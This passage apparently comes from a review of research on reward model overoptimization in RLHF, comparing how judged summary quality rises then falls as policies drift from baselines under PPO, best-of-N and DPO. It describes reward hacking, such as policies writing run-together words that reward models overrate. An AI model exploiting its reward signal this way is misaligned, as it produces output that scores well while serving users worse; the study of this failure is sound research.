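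The formulas worked well on data that Gao and colleagues had not used to choose them. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory at the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

PPO and best-of-N look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with human ratings. But PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy's score to reach the same true quality as best-of-N, and it later peaked at a higher true quality.

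### Fitting the formulas to human ratings

The 2020 human curve has the general shape that the reinforcement learning formula describes. The formula also gives a rough upper limit on where that curve peaked. It puts the peak at about 1/7.4 of the KL divergence at which the gain over the supervised baseline returns to zero. The policy at 250 nats wrote summaries plainly worse than the baseline's, so the gain had already turned negative, and by the formula the peak came before 250/7.4, or about 34 nats. This limit is loose, and it assumes that a formula fitted to a simulated judge also holds for human labelers.

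Human ratings would need to be much more precise to test the formulas themselves. If optimization raises the preference score by 20 percentage points at the peak, the two formulas in the table differ by only about 2 points at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence and at twice it. The comparisons listed for two of the rm3 policies give standard errors of 3.4 points. Each policy would need about 2,500 labels for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors, even if the position of the peak were known. The formulas differ clearly only far beyond the peak, where the 2020 paper describes a single policy. The human curve is also compressed there, because a preference score cannot fall below zero, while a gold score can fall without limit.

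The two AlpacaFarm points for best-of-N show the same difficulty. Since best-of-16 and best-of-1024 were about equally good, the best-of-N formula places the peak halfway between them in d, at N of about 100. It also implies that best-of-16 already had about 92% of the maximum gain, so the win rate at the peak would have been only about 0.6 points higher than at N = 16, a third of one standard error. The ratings fit a flat line from N = 16 onward as well as they fit the formula.

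### Varying the penalty or stopping early

Stiennon and colleagues produced the 2020 curve by training each policy with a different KL coefficient. Later teams mostly varied the length of training instead. Bai and colleagues collected human ratings of snapshots from single runs, and Dubois and colleagues varied the number of PPO steps. If a KL penalty affects human ratings in the same way as early stopping, as it affected simulated ratings in Gao and colleagues' experiments, then varying the KL coefficient and varying the length of training measure the same curve.

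That would also make the experiment cheaper, because a team could train one policy without a penalty and pay people to rate a dozen snapshots of it, instead of training a dozen policies. All the points would come from the same run, so differences between runs could not be mistaken for effects of optimization. The team would still need a second run to see how much the curve varies between runs.

The evidence that a penalty acts like early stopping comes from one size of policy and reward model, 1.2 billion parameters each. But Gao and colleagues also found that, at the same distance, a penalized policy earned a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but no higher gold score. The gap between prediction and rating in the 2020 plot may therefore be somewhat wider than snapshots from an unpenalized run would have shown.

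### Model judges on the Reddit task

Other teams have since run experiments on the Reddit summaries, using language models as judges. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that use OpenAI's human comparisons without training a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

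DPO turns the ideal solution to the penalized problem around. In that solution, a summary's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), up to a constant for each post. The score r must then equal β·log(π/π_SFT), again up to a constant, so the policy itself can serve as a reward model. Putting this into the reward model's usual loss gives

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(preferred)/π_SFT(preferred)] − β·log[π(other)/π_SFT(other)] )

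and training the policy on this loss needs neither sampling nor PPO. The coefficient β still controls how far the policy moves. To predict that labelers will choose a summary 73% of the time, the two terms must differ by 1. At β = 0.5, the logarithms must differ by 2 nats, and at β = 0.05 by 20.

The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two variants: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained each size and method with seven values of β, for 63 combinations in total. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with the reference summaries.

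Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The largest models trained with the β settings that allowed the most drift usually did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO was least affected, and its largest model showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline.

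These policies never search during training for text that a separate reward model scores highly, so the fall cannot come from exploiting such a model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose a post has three possible summaries, A, B and C, and labelers compared A with B twice, with each winning once. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest when they remain equally likely, whatever their total probability. A policy that writes C almost every time, and A and B equally rarely, therefore has the same loss as one that splits its output evenly between A and B, even though no labeler has judged C.

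The team also fitted formulas to the win rates. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data did not distinguish the two even with this many trained models and a cheap judge.

A 2024 project led by Hugging Face stayed closer to the original method. It rebuilt the whole 2020 pipeline, using PPO and the original human comparisons, and trained the same three model sizes with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 judged summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy better than the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time.

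Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from their baselines, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One summary begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme" and continues without spaces. Like the 2020 template, it stays on the post's subject but is badly written. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty took 2.5 and 4.3 points off the two runs' rewards, yet both ended with a higher total reward than the others, so the reward models must have overrated this text by several points.

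All the runs used the same KL coefficient, so this was not a planned sweep, and the differences came from the random seeds. OpenAI's own 1.3-billion-parameter policy had moved only 18 nats at that coefficient. The coefficient alone is therefore an unreliable measure of optimization strength, and a curve should use the distance each policy actually moved. The 1-billion-parameter reward models also agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing, so the two may have differed over good summaries as well as bad ones. Run-together words are clearly a fault, however, whatever the judge preferred.

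Other studies of the Reddit task are less informative about quality. Eisenstein and colleagues optimized against a single reward model and used a larger one to judge quality, which declined slightly with the lightest penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty on the same posts but plotted only the reward model's score against KL divergence, not judged quality.

### Recent work still relies on simulation

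Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that, to their knowledge, nearly all earlier work on reward over-optimization relies on simulated settings, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to score a policy as it trains.

The paper also includes a test in what it calls a non-synthetic setting. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset instead of labels from a gold reward model. They then optimized against it with PPO and two other methods and compared snapshots after 79 and 158 training steps. The paper describes the results as human evaluation, but GPT-4o made the judgments.

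Under ordinary PPO, the Elo score went from 1178 at the start to 1182 after 79 steps and 1164 after 158. The decline is small, though Dai and colleagues call it severe. The 79-step model beat the 158-step model in 52.6% of comparisons. Nearly all the published win rates are multiples of 1/504, which suggests about 500 judgments for each pair. The standard error would then be about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a 2.6-point lead. The reward model's score rose throughout, so the results do show that PPO failed to produce the improvement the reward model predicted.

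Gold reward models were still in use in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a sweep over six KL coefficients, from 0 to 0.2, to choose one for training, and uses a gold reward model to measure win rates against reference responses.

The table lists the studies that measured judged quality at more than one optimization strength, and the Hugging Face runs, which reached different strengths by accident. Only the two rows from 2020 combine the Reddit task with human ratings.

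| Study | Task | Optimizer | Judge | Range of optimization | Did judged quality fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO | Reddit summaries | PPO against rm3 | People | Several KL coefficients, up to 250 nats | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, best-of-N | Reddit summaries | Best-of-N | People | N up to 2048 (6.6 nats) | Yes with ROUGE, unclear with reward models |
| Bai and colleagues | Chat assistance | PPO | Crowdworkers | Snapshots from four runs, typically under 100 nats | None reported, but ratings did not match predictions |
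| Dubois and colleagues | Following instructions | PPO, best-of-N, expert iteration | Crowdworkers | More PPO steps, N up to 1024 | Yes |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpful and harmless answers | Safe RLHF | People and GPT-4 | Three rounds, with new labels each time | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Following instructions | PPO, best-of-N | 6-billion-parameter gold reward model | PPO mostly without a penalty, N up to 60,000 | Yes |
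| Eisenstein and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Reinforcement learning | Larger reward model | KL coefficients down to 0.01 | Slightly, with a single reward model |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries | DPO, IPO, SLiC | GPT-4 Turbo | Seven coefficients at each of three sizes | Yes, except for the largest IPO model |
| Hugging Face | Reddit summaries | PPO | GPT-3.5 | One coefficient, four seeds per size | Yes, in two runs at about 50 and 85 nats |
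| Dai and colleagues | General instructions | PPO | GPT-4o | 0, 79 and 158 training steps | Slightly, within the likely error |
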